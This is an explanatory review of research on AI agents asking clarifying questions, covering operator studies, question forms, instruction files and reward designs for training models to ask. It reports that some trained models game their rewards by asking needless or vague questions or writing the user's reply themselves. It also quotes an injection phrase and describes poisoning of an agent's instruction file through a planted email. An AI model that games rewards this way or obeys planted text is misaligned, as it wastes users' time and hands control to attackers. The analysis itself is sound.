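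Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They answered questions from an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and accepted or rejected its plans. They were not professional planners, so the software showed them the notes and could check each plan. Even so, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. Many of these replies said only that the plan was wrong. When a language model with the same notes played the operator, it left out the fact in only 7% of its replies to a wrong plan.

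People therefore often failed to mention facts that were on their screens. The rules may be partly responsible. They told operators to answer only questions about a specific object, such as a named vehicle, and some people may have thought they shouldn't correct a plan unprompted. But the language model had the same rules. People's replies were also generally short, averaging 24 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation.

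Bare rejections still helped. The first plan was impossible to carry out in 33% of the sessions, but after up to two revisions, the plan was impossible in only 8%. Outside a test, though, nobody may notice that the first plan is wrong until a vehicle is late.

Tang and colleagues then tested four models on all 43 tasks, with a simulated operator that left out about as much as people do:

| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
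|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts in advance, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly learned relevant facts only slightly more often than they learned the twins. This difference disappeared on a set of 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

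In one way, the test is harder than questioning a dispatcher in a real office. The test's operator doesn't answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", because a single one could reveal every note. A real dispatcher might well reply that vehicle 1 has to be back early. People can probably recall this morning's breakdown more easily than a preference they have never put into words.

### Patients who leave out symptoms

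*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, gave medical scenarios written with doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models from 2024, and the others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

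The models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario directly, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. These people did worse at this than people without a model, and were no better at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people had not told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were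 not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

The comparison favors the models, because a scenario written with doctors contains everything relevant and real patients don't arrive with one. But the participants could copy from that text, and many still left things out. Some asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions. Newer models may interview people better.

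### Why people leave things out

Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Similarly, a dispatcher can't tell that a plan depends on vehicle 1's return time and not on vehicle 2's without working through the routes, which is the job the dispatcher gave the agent. The agent therefore has to ask about the particular vehicle, and it helps to explain what the answer would change.

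People also don't know what information the assistant already has. The dispatcher may assume that the 10:00 return is in the records, because it should be. The same problem arises when the assistant asks someone to adjust a forecast, and here too it can help by mentioning what it used, for example "the records show 11:40".

Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so a question about which file to change may reach someone who has no opinion. By the strictest measure, 15% of sessions succeeded when the person seemed new to the subject, compared with 28% to 33% when they seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. Claude rated people's knowledge from the transcripts,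 and something other than knowledge could explain the difference. Still, it makes sense to let people answer "I don't know" and suggest someone who might know.

None of this fully explains the omissions in Ask2Decide, where people had the answers and a check that could show them the plan was wrong. They may have thought that "no, that's wrong" was a complete reply.

### Forms and ready-made options

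A form makes it harder to leave out the one fact the assistant needs. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, describes how such forms work in *Elicitation* (2026). When a tool lacks information, it returns a request for input instead of a result. The application shows the person a form and a message explaining why the tool needs the information, then repeats the original call with the answers attached. Each field accepts text, a number, yes or no, or a choice from a list. The standard excludes more complicated structures to keep the forms simple.

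The person can accept, decline or cancel. Declining is an explicit refusal, while cancelling includes closing the window or pressing Escape. A tool might offer an alternative after a refusal but ask again later after a cancellation. If the dispatcher closes a form about vehicle 1, they haven't confirmed that 11:40 is still right.

Fields can have default values, which applications should fill in beforehand. This saves typing, but a dispatcher who clicks "submit" without reading could confirm an outdated time. Leaving a field blank would be safer if a wrong value could do real damage.

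The standard also bars forms from requesting passwords, access keys or payment details. The tool must send the person to a web page to enter these details, so that the details never reach the model. The application must show which tool is requesting the information and let people change their answers before sending them. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, has adopted the same design.

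Some tools let the model write the answer options itself. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes one that Claude uses to ask multiple-choice questions. Each option has a label and a description, and the person can sometimes select several. Claude stops work until the person answers, however long that takes. Spring, a framework for Java programs, has a similar tool that allows two to four options per question (Spring, 2026).

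Descriptions help people who don't know what is at stake, and options help those who can recognise the right answer but not describe it. But a list can limit people to what the model thought of, so a good one leaves room for another answer. If the only choices are 11:40 and 11:00, a busy dispatcher may pick 11:00 instead of explaining that it should be 10:00.

Anthropic's guide also describes how an application can let a person approve, change or reject a command before Claude runs it. If the person rejects the command, the application sends Claude a message that can explain why. If the person changes it, Claude sees the result but isn't told about the change, so someone can correct the same folder name ten times without telling Claude the right name.

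### Plans and standing instructions

A plan can remind people of facts they would not have thought to mention. A dispatcher who sees vehicle 1 returning at 11:20 in the plan may remember that it has to be back by 10:00. But the Ask2Decide sessions suggest that many people will reject a bad plan without saying why. The agent should then ask which vehicle or time is wrong before it tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude asks questions especially often in plan mode.

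Programmers can avoid repeating facts that apply to every task by putting them in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active software projects.

Researchers disagree about how much these files help. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a file finished in a median of 70 seconds, down from 99, and wrote 20% less output on average. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that files generated by a model raised costs by more than 20% and slightly lowered the success rate. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points. Neither change in the success rate was statistically significant.

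The agents did follow the files. They used a tool called uv about 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But many files also contain overviews of the code, and these did not help the agents find the right place to work any sooner, presumably because the agents could already find it by searching.

This test gave the files little chance to supply private information. Many of the original bug reports were vague, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them as detailed specifications, using the correct solution as a guide. This was reasonable for a fair test of coding, but it added much of the information that a file might have supplied. The tests also checked whether the code worked, and a developer may reject working code that ignores the team's conventions.

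Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gives another reason for the weak results. In 288 runs with two agents, context files made no measurable difference to how often the code was correct. Khatri found that the near misses came mostly from engineering mistakes, which no fact about the project would have prevented. However, the study covered only 17 tasks and would have missed even a fairly large effect.

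One of the files included a one-line warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which may have helped. With that file, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. These differences come from only five tasks and could be chance, but they fit Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to include only what the agent cannot already read elsewhere in the project.

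### The same model in different harnesses

Whether an assistant asks questions depends partly on its *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a way to reach the person. A developer can prevent questions by accident. According to Anthropic, Claude can't ask clarifying questions if a developer restricts it to a list of tools that omits the question tool.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Three attempts at each combination made 20,160 runs.

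In a harness called NullClaw, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Even so, NullClaw was not better for every model. Switching to it from the OpenClaw harness raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two GPT models were the best of the five with complete instructions and the worst with incomplete ones. Developers therefore have to test the model and harness together, on requests that leave out information.

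Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how much the answers would have helped, assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as the same model and harness with complete instructions:

estimated gain = average of *C* × (*F* − *J*)

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *F* is its success rate with complete instructions, and *J* is 1 if the run succeeded anyway. An agent that never asks gains nothing, however useful the answer would have been.

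| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

A missing goal usually stops the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask, whereas an agent can keep working without knowing a constraint. The agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished task broke a rule that nobody had mentioned. They seldom asked, as the small gain in the last row shows. No run succeeded, so *J* was always zero, and if the runs with questions were otherwise typical, only about 3.2/76.5 ≈ 4% of runs included a question.

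The zero is partly a result of the test, which offered agents tools whose use broke the hidden rules. But the same thing could plausibly happen in an office, where an agent can easily email a customer list without learning that this needs approval. Operators should state such limits at the start, as Huang and colleagues recommend, or the form should ask for them every time.

### Answers that are outdated, mistaken or planted

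An answer may be right when someone gives it and wrong a month later. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects with outdated instruction files. For example, a file might require one way of recording messages while all the existing code used another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those. Outdated files are probably common, since Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of the files had never changed after they were added.

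Xu and Wu attribute this to developers training models to rank instructions above anything a tool returns. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. This ranking is useful because it stops a web page from taking control of an agent with a line such as "ignore your previous instructions".

Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But the documentation was the outdated source in every project. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet changed the old code, the same sentence would make the agent follow the old convention. A date beside each instruction would help the agent tell these cases apart.

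The right expiry date depends on why the records lack the fact. Tang and colleagues sort their hidden facts into five kinds, and the last column suggests what to do with each:

| Why the records lack it | Example from Ask2Decide | How long to keep the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | Vans hold 60 crates at most | Add it to the records and review it occasionally |
| Accident | A truck broke down this morning | Until the end of the day, then ask again |
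| New information | A hotel chain has ordered 600 kg of sweets | Until the order is complete |
| System update | The grid company has new limits on changes in output | Until the rules next change |
| Mistake in the records | A carer's certificate has lapsed | Correct the record and check again at renewal |

When an answer expires, the agent can keep it as a reason to ask again if the fact still matters to the plan.

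People also give mistaken answers, or the agent misunderstands correct ones. If the agent reads the answer back, the person may notice the error, especially if the agent also states a consequence. "Vehicle 1, 10:00" is easy to approve without thinking, but someone who meant vehicle 2 will probably object to "vehicle 1 will skip its last two passengers". This won't help if the person believes something false, so when a mistake would be serious, the agent should check the answer against another source, such as the driver's timetable.

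Sometimes the person who answers has no authority to make the decision. A driver may know that vehicle 1 is running late but not be allowed to waive a limit on how long passengers spend on board. The Model Context Protocol requires tools to tie each request to the user's identity, and remote tools that store information about users should get that identity from the login where possible. A login shows who answered, but the organisation still has to specify who may change which rules.

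An attacker can also plant an answer, for instance in an email that claims to come from the dispatcher. If the agent reads the email with a tool, the model's training should make it treat the text as information, not as an instruction. But if the agent saves the claim in its instruction file, the text would carry the authority of an instruction in the next session, according to Xu and Wu. The agent should therefore record where each fact came from, and keep anything it has only read in an email or on a web page out of that file until an authorised person confirms it.

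### A question for the dispatcher

Suppose the agent has drafted routes for two vehicles, and vehicle 1 returns at 11:20. Before it asks anything, it can run the planning software again with earlier return times. An earlier return for vehicle 1 changes the routes, but one for vehicle 2 does not, so the agent asks only about vehicle 1. Tang and colleagues propose ranking possible questions with such software but haven't tested it. The agent might write:

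> According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, and in my draft it returns at 11:20. Does it have to be back earlier today? If so, I'll move some of its passengers to vehicle 2.

The message tells the dispatcher what the agent already has and why the answer matters. The form below it uses only the simple fields that the Model Context Protocol allows:

| Field | Type | Filled in beforehand |
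|---|---|---|
| Does vehicle 1 have to be back before 11:20? | Yes, no or I don't know | Nothing |
| If yes, by when? | Date and time | Nothing |
| How long does this apply? | Today only or until further notice | Today only |
| If you don't know, who would? | Text, optional | Nothing |
| Is there anything this plan must not do? | Text, optional | Nothing |

The return time starts blank because a wrong default could ruin the plan. "Today only" is a safer default, since at worst the agent will ask again tomorrow. The last field is there because agents rarely ask about constraints.

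If the dispatcher enters 10:00, the agent should redo the routes and reply with the new return time and the names of the passengers who have moved. It should then store the answer with the dispatcher's name, the time and an expiry of midnight. If the dispatcher closes the form without answering, the agent should ask again before vehicle 1 leaves.

The agent also has to check whether the answer makes other facts important. In Ask2Decide, this task limits each ride to 25 minutes. The limit has a regret of zero for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that knows the day's other facts. If the agent asks about ride times and learns of the limit, someone should add it to the records so that nobody has to answer the same question tomorrow.

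## Training models to ask

The agent in the dispatcher example asks about vehicle 1 because a developer set it up to test its plan and send a form. Without that setup, a model with ordinary training would more likely have relied on the records and sent out the routes. Several research groups have tried to train models to ask, mostly using small models.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

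Developers usually finish training an assistant with human ratings. Raters read a conversation and pick the best of several possible next replies, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this step teaches models to guess rather than ask. When a rater compares a finished sales report with the question "When does your financial year start?", only the report does the job right away. The benefit of the question appears two messages later, in a part of the conversation the rater never sees.

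Zhang and colleagues offer this as speculation, but there is some support for it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding by Omar Shaikh and others that models ask fewer follow-up questions after training on human preferences. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the scoring goes wrong. A simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The second asks which method to use and how to handle errors. A language model scoring the replies for helpfulness preferred the first, although its code was wrong. Scoring them by whether the code worked gave both zero, because the second reply contained no finished code.

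Automatic tests have a similar problem. Elfeki and colleagues point out that standard coding benchmarks give an agent the same mark for a lucky guess as for an answer it checked with someone. The incentive is worse if a developer trains on such tasks with nobody there to answer questions, because an agent that guesses between two equally likely readings gets half a mark on average, while one that stops to ask gets nothing.

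Giving a model someone to ask during training is not enough to teach it to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model with a simulated user who could answer its questions, but rewarded it only for correct answers. After training, it asked about only 8.7% of the ambiguous requests. The model had never asked a question in their tests before this training, so its attempts probably included too few questions for the reward to reinforce.

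### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by letting the conversation continue before raters judge the reply. If the reply is a question, each rater answers it, sees what the model does with the answer, and then says whether they got what they wanted.

Suppose five people send the same request for third-quarter sales. Three mean calendar quarters, and two work for firms whose financial year starts in February. A report on July to September would satisfy three of them. Asking about the financial year and then writing a report for each person might satisfy four, if one report contained an arithmetic error. Because asking satisfies more people, training makes the model more likely to ask. If all five had meant calendar quarters, both replies could have satisfied everyone. Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of answering directly,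 so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessarily.

They tested this on short factual questions, using language models to simulate the raters. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The scores measure how well the model's answers matched the ones different people expected, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Training | Ambiguous questions | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
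| Answers directly | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| Always asks, after fine-tuning on example questions | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Always asks, with further training on ratings of single replies | 26.7 | 36.2 |
| Always asks, with further training on ratings of the conversation | 31.7 | 42.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with training on ratings of the conversation | 25.1 | 35.2 |

Adding ratings of single replies to fine-tuning barely improved results, while adding ratings of the conversation improved them by about five points. This fits the researchers' explanation of why ordinary training fails.

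The models learned what to ask much better than when to ask. As the last row shows, a model that chose for itself when to ask kept only about a third of the benefit of always asking. In the version based on Llama 2, the model's choices agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often but at random.

The right-hand column is also odd because asking raised the score from 31.2 to 42.9, though a question with one answer shouldn't need clarifying. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarification helps in general, but the simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it word for word, which would not have removed a strong hint.

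### From better questions to whole conversations

An earlier method, STaR-GATE, used no raters. Andukuri and colleagues gave one model an everyday task, such as suggesting a recipe, and had a second model play a user with an invented life story. GPT-4, which could see the story, wrote an ideal answer for that person. The first model then held ten conversations about each task. The researchers kept the conversation that most raised the probability of the ideal answer, fine-tuned the first model on the conversations they kept, and repeated the process.

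After two rounds of training, the model gave answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When the original model wrote its answers from the trained model's conversations, the preference rate never exceeded 57%. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to use what the user had said, in addition to asking better questions.

STaR-GATE rewards a conversation for making a known answer more likely, but it doesn't count the user's time. CollabLLM does. To score a reply, Wu and colleagues simulate several ways the conversation might continue, score each one as a whole, and take the average:

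reward for a reply = average of [task success − min(*λ* × length, 1) + engagement]

Here *λ* is the penalty for each word fragment the user has to read or write, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. With this reward, the two questions about the word-splitting function scored far higher than the code written without asking, because the simulated user's answers led to a program that worked. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit.

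Wu and colleagues also ran the only test with people among the training studies in this section. They had 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each write a document with one of three assistants, all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. People using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the comparison models and spent 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model. They also finished 15.6% faster than people whose assistant was only instructed to ask questions, one of whom complained that the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". However, the study required at least eight turns of conversation, which suits a model trained to converse. Someone who wanted a paragraph in one turn might have preferred the untrained model.

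CollabLLM also learned to ask unnecessary questions. The researchers trained one version on coding and tested it on questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, and on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

### Rewarding questions that users can answer

A reward for the whole conversation doesn't identify which question helped, and calculating it takes a lot of computation when the task is long. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) wanted to train a model to ask about incomplete bug reports. To score one set of questions by its results, they would have had to run a coding agent for up to 30 steps. Instead, they worked out beforehand what makes a question useful and rewarded the model for asking questions with those qualities.

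They began by removing different kinds of information from bug reports, which lowered an agent's success rate at fixing the bugs from 43.8% to 23.7%. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several causes, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. Error messages contributed most and links to outside documents least, although the margins of error overlapped.

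Their model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and only writes questions. A separate agent receives the answers and fixes the bug. In training, CLARITI's reward for a set of questions was

reward = ¼ × (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

- *New* is the share of questions that the bug report doesn't already answer.
- *Varied* is the share that neither repeat each other nor could fit almost any bug.
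- *Answerable* is the share whose answers appear in the complete report, which stands in for what the user knows.
- *Relevant* is the average importance of the information requested, from 0.34 for error messages to 0.065 for outside links.

Language models made all four judgements. The checks run in this order, and a set that fails one of them earns nothing. The order matters because, without the first check, CLARITI could have scored well on answerability by asking for information already in the report, which a user can easily supply.

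The researchers then tested the questions on 250 incomplete bug reports from other projects.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per task | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the reward for relevant questions | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
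| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| None needed (complete reports) | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions, mainly because it asked about different things. Error messages accounted for 26% of its questions and 10% of GPT-5's. In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked none.

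Both rewards that the researchers removed seem to matter, but the table doesn't show clearly why. Removing the reward for answerable questions lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, while the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that unanswerable questions distract the coding agent. They may be right, but such a small drop in that share seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, and some of it could be chance variation between training runs.

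CLARITI's questions were also far from good in absolute terms. More than 60% asked for information that was missing from the complete report or already in the incomplete one, and a real user would have had to read those questions too.

### Rewarding a question for what the reply changes

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk (September 2026), scores each question by how much the user's reply helps a model find the right answer, and it doesn't require ranking information by importance. It separately rewards asking only when the request is ambiguous. The training data must include the right answer to each request and a label marking the request as ambiguous or clear.

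Let *P* be the probability that a model gives to the right answer. The reward for a question is

question reward = 0.3 × [ln *P*(with the reply) − ln *P*(without the reply)]

The bracketed term stays between −0.5 and 2, so one question can earn at most 0.6. The calculation "without the reply" removes only the user's reply and keeps the question in the conversation, so a question earns nothing for sounding intelligent.

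The reward for asking at the right time depends only on whether the model asked at least one question:

| | Asked | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Finally, the answer itself earns between 0 and 1, according to how many words it shares with the right one.

One of Li and colleagues' examples concerns a company's tax records. The user asks for the amount of the "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The user means 2019. Suppose that the scoring model gives the right figure a probability of 0.2 at first, that naming the year raises this to 0.8, and that a vague exchange raises it only to 0.21. (These probabilities are invented.) For the question about the year, the calculation is

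0.3 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2) = 0.3 × 1.386 = 0.416

The model could respond to the request in four ways:

| What the model does | Question reward | Reward for timing | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Which period?" and answers correctly | 0.416 | +0.3 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Asks "Could you provide more context?" and answers wrongly | 0.015 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Guesses correctly | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.70 |
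| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.30 |

A lucky guess now earns less than an answer the model has checked. The table also shows why Li and colleagues need two rewards. The timing reward is the same for vague and precise questions, so on its own it would teach the model to ask a question, even a useless one.

These totals show the incentives, but the training method doesn't use them directly. The model makes five attempts at each request, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. It compares the question rewards separately from the rest, so a good question can get credit even if the model later misreads the table.

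The model that calculates *P* is a copy that doesn't change during training. If the model in training scored its own questions, the scoring standard would shift as the model changed. When Li and colleagues tried this, the share of ambiguous requests that the model asked about fell from 87% to 23%. They mention two related methods, IGPO and InfoPO, that use the model in training to score the information gained.

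The main test was a set of questions about company finances. The accuracy scores are for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They measure how much its answers overlap with the right answers, on a scale out of 100.

| Rewards used, besides the one for the answer | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
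| Timing only | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Question only | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for timing mostly determines how often the model asks, and the question reward improves what it does with the reply. But the question reward seems to encourage needless questions, since the model asked questions on 26.0% of clear requests with it and 16.7% without it. A very informative reply can earn the model up to 0.6, more than the 0.3 penalty for asking about a clear request.

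Most requests in this collection are clear, so a model that asks about 26% of the clear ones asks many needless questions. If 16 of every 100 requests are ambiguous, the model asks about 14 of those and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of the requests it asks about would be clear already. The same method did much better with Google's Gemma model, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. With the same mix of requests, about one in six of those it asked about would be clear. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a developer can't assume that these settings will suit another model.

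### Training that carries over to other work

CLARITI asks all its questions before the work begins, and the CIGAsk tests involve looking up a single answer. Elfeki and colleagues trained an agent on tasks that each lacked several facts, and the agent had to find these gaps while it worked. They trained separate versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on database queries and software repairs, with 120 tasks for each.

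The agent earned 0.3 for each question about a fact the researchers had hidden. It lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end it also earned the share of hidden facts it had asked about. In a task with four hidden facts, a question that finds a new one therefore earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If *p* is the chance that a question will succeed, asking increases the total reward when

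0.55*p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 15%

The numbers in the reward thus determine how much interrupting the operator counts against the agent. A developer who wants fewer interruptions could raise the penalty. With a penalty of 0.55, the agent would gain by asking only if the question was more likely than not to succeed.

The reward included nothing for completing the task, but completion rates still rose because the tasks were impossible without the hidden facts. Elfeki and colleagues report that the score for asking rose by 28 percentage points on database queries and 17 on software repairs. This score combines the share of the agent's questions that were relevant with the share of hidden facts it asked about. A chart in *HiL-Bench* gives the actual scores, and its middle column shows agents tested on the kind of work they had not trained on.

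| Test tasks | Asking, before training | Asking, trained on the other kind | Asking, trained on the same kind | Completed, before training | Completed, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software repairs | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a general ability to notice uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than rules for one kind of work. The transfer is impressive, but it was a little under half of the gain from training on the same kind of work, so a good part of what the agent learned seems specific to the work it trained on. Both kinds of task also used the same tool for asking, and the same program answered, so some of the transfer may come from learning what sort of question that program accepts.

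The test had only 30 tasks of each kind, so a completion rate of 7% is about two software repairs. The better questions are good evidence that training works, but the agent was still far from useful on the harder tasks.

### How the training goes wrong

A model can earn a high reward for asking without becoming more useful. Each of these failures would look different in the sales report:

| Failure | In the sales report | What a developer can check |
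|---|---|---|
| Asking every time | Asks which months to use when the request lists them | How often it asks about clear requests |
| Vague questions | "Could you tell me more about the report?" | Whether the replies add anything |
| Questions fitted to the simulated user | Asks for details that only someone with a full specification would have | Whether the gains last with a different simulated user, and with people |
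| Asking in place of effort | Asks what the sales tables are called | How much it looks up before its first question |

In STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions alone, and it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions instead. Including the model's own answers in the training data fixed this. Using GPT-4's ideal answers did not work, because they contained details from the user's life story that hadn't come up in the conversation, and the model learned to invent such details.

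Penalties for needless questions are also common, but the evidence for them is less direct. CIGAsk's timing reward combines a penalty for asking about clear requests with an incentive to ask about ambiguous ones. Li and colleagues removed both together, which doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Their results do show that instructions are a poor substitute for training. When a prompt let the same Qwen model choose when to ask, it asked about 41% of clear requests and only 33% of ambiguous ones.

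Comparing models trained with and without CIGAsk's question reward gives decent evidence that the reward reduces vague questions such as "Could you provide more context?" The reward made a larger difference at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The model also sometimes wrote the user's reply after its own question, or restated the request without asking anything. Removing the reward for timing roughly doubled the rate of such failures.

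Simulated users cause a problem that is harder to detect, because training and testing often use the same kind of program. STaR-GATE's preference rate was 72%, but it peaked at 65% and 62% when two other models played the user. Replacing CIGAsk's simulated user with another 7-billion-parameter model during training made little difference, but a 3-billion-parameter one cut accuracy from 79.5 to 67.7. The smaller model's replies matched what the user was supposed to want in only one of eight cases checked, and its wrong answers would have penalized good questions.

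Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several different simulated users, but they did not test this. Variety would help only if it included the ways people actually behave. Li and colleagues' simulated user teaches precise questions by following strict rules, such as supplying only the detail requested and asking for a more specific question when the model is vague. But people in the Ask2Decide sessions often left out the one fact that mattered, and a real dispatcher might answer "anything else?" with exactly the fact the model needs. A model trained with Li and colleagues' simulated user may stop asking open questions that would have worked, and may be too quick to treat a short reply as complete.

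There is less evidence about models asking questions instead of finding the answers themselves. The closest evidence comes from early in CLARITI's training, when it often asked for information that was already in the bug report. Such questions became less common as training continued, which suggests that the reward for new questions worked, but the researchers did not test CLARITI without it. That reward also compares questions only with the report, so it does not discourage questions that the agent could have answered by reading the code.

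Elfeki and colleagues' tasks better address the risk that agents learn to ask for information they could look up. Annotators checked that each hidden fact appeared nowhere in the files, so a question about something the agent could have found there counted as irrelevant and incurred a 0.1 penalty. None of these studies reports whether agents searched less after training, which would be the most direct sign of the problem. A developer could measure this by counting the files an agent opens before its first question and comparing the counts from before and after training.

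All of these results come from models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and CIGAsk, the most precise of the methods, has no results above 9 billion. With 3 billion parameters, CIGAsk's model asked about 54% of ambiguous requests and 18% of clear ones. With 7 billion, it asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Larger models may need less training of this kind because they are better at guessing what is missing. They may also be better at earning the reward without helping anyone.

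Most of the methods also require a correct result that is known in advance. This is easy to get for a trivia question or a bug that somebody has already fixed. The sales report has no known correct result until the finance manager has checked it, so a developer who wanted to train on such work would first have to collect many reports with corrections and the reasons for them.

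## Testing whether a model asks well

The finance manager's corrected reports would also be useful for testing an assistant. But checking only the final report would not show whether the assistant asks well. If it picks one of two sales tables at random, it will be right half the time. Many tests allow three attempts and count a single success as a pass, so random guessing would pass 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time.

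Lucky guesses inflate scores. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. The researchers reviewed 78 runs in which four models chose the right item on tasks meant to call for clarification. In 69 of these runs, the agent chose while at least two different items still fitted the request. The agent got a clarifying answer before choosing in only three runs.

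### What a sound test needs

A tester needs two versions of each task, one with all the information and one with some of it removed. If an assistant fails at both, it may just be bad at the task. If it succeeds at both without asking, it may have guessed the missing fact or found it in the files, which the tester has to rule out. Some tasks should need no question at all, because otherwise an assistant that always asks could get a perfect score. Each question should also lower the assistant's score somewhat. Someone has to answer the questions roughly as the real operator would.

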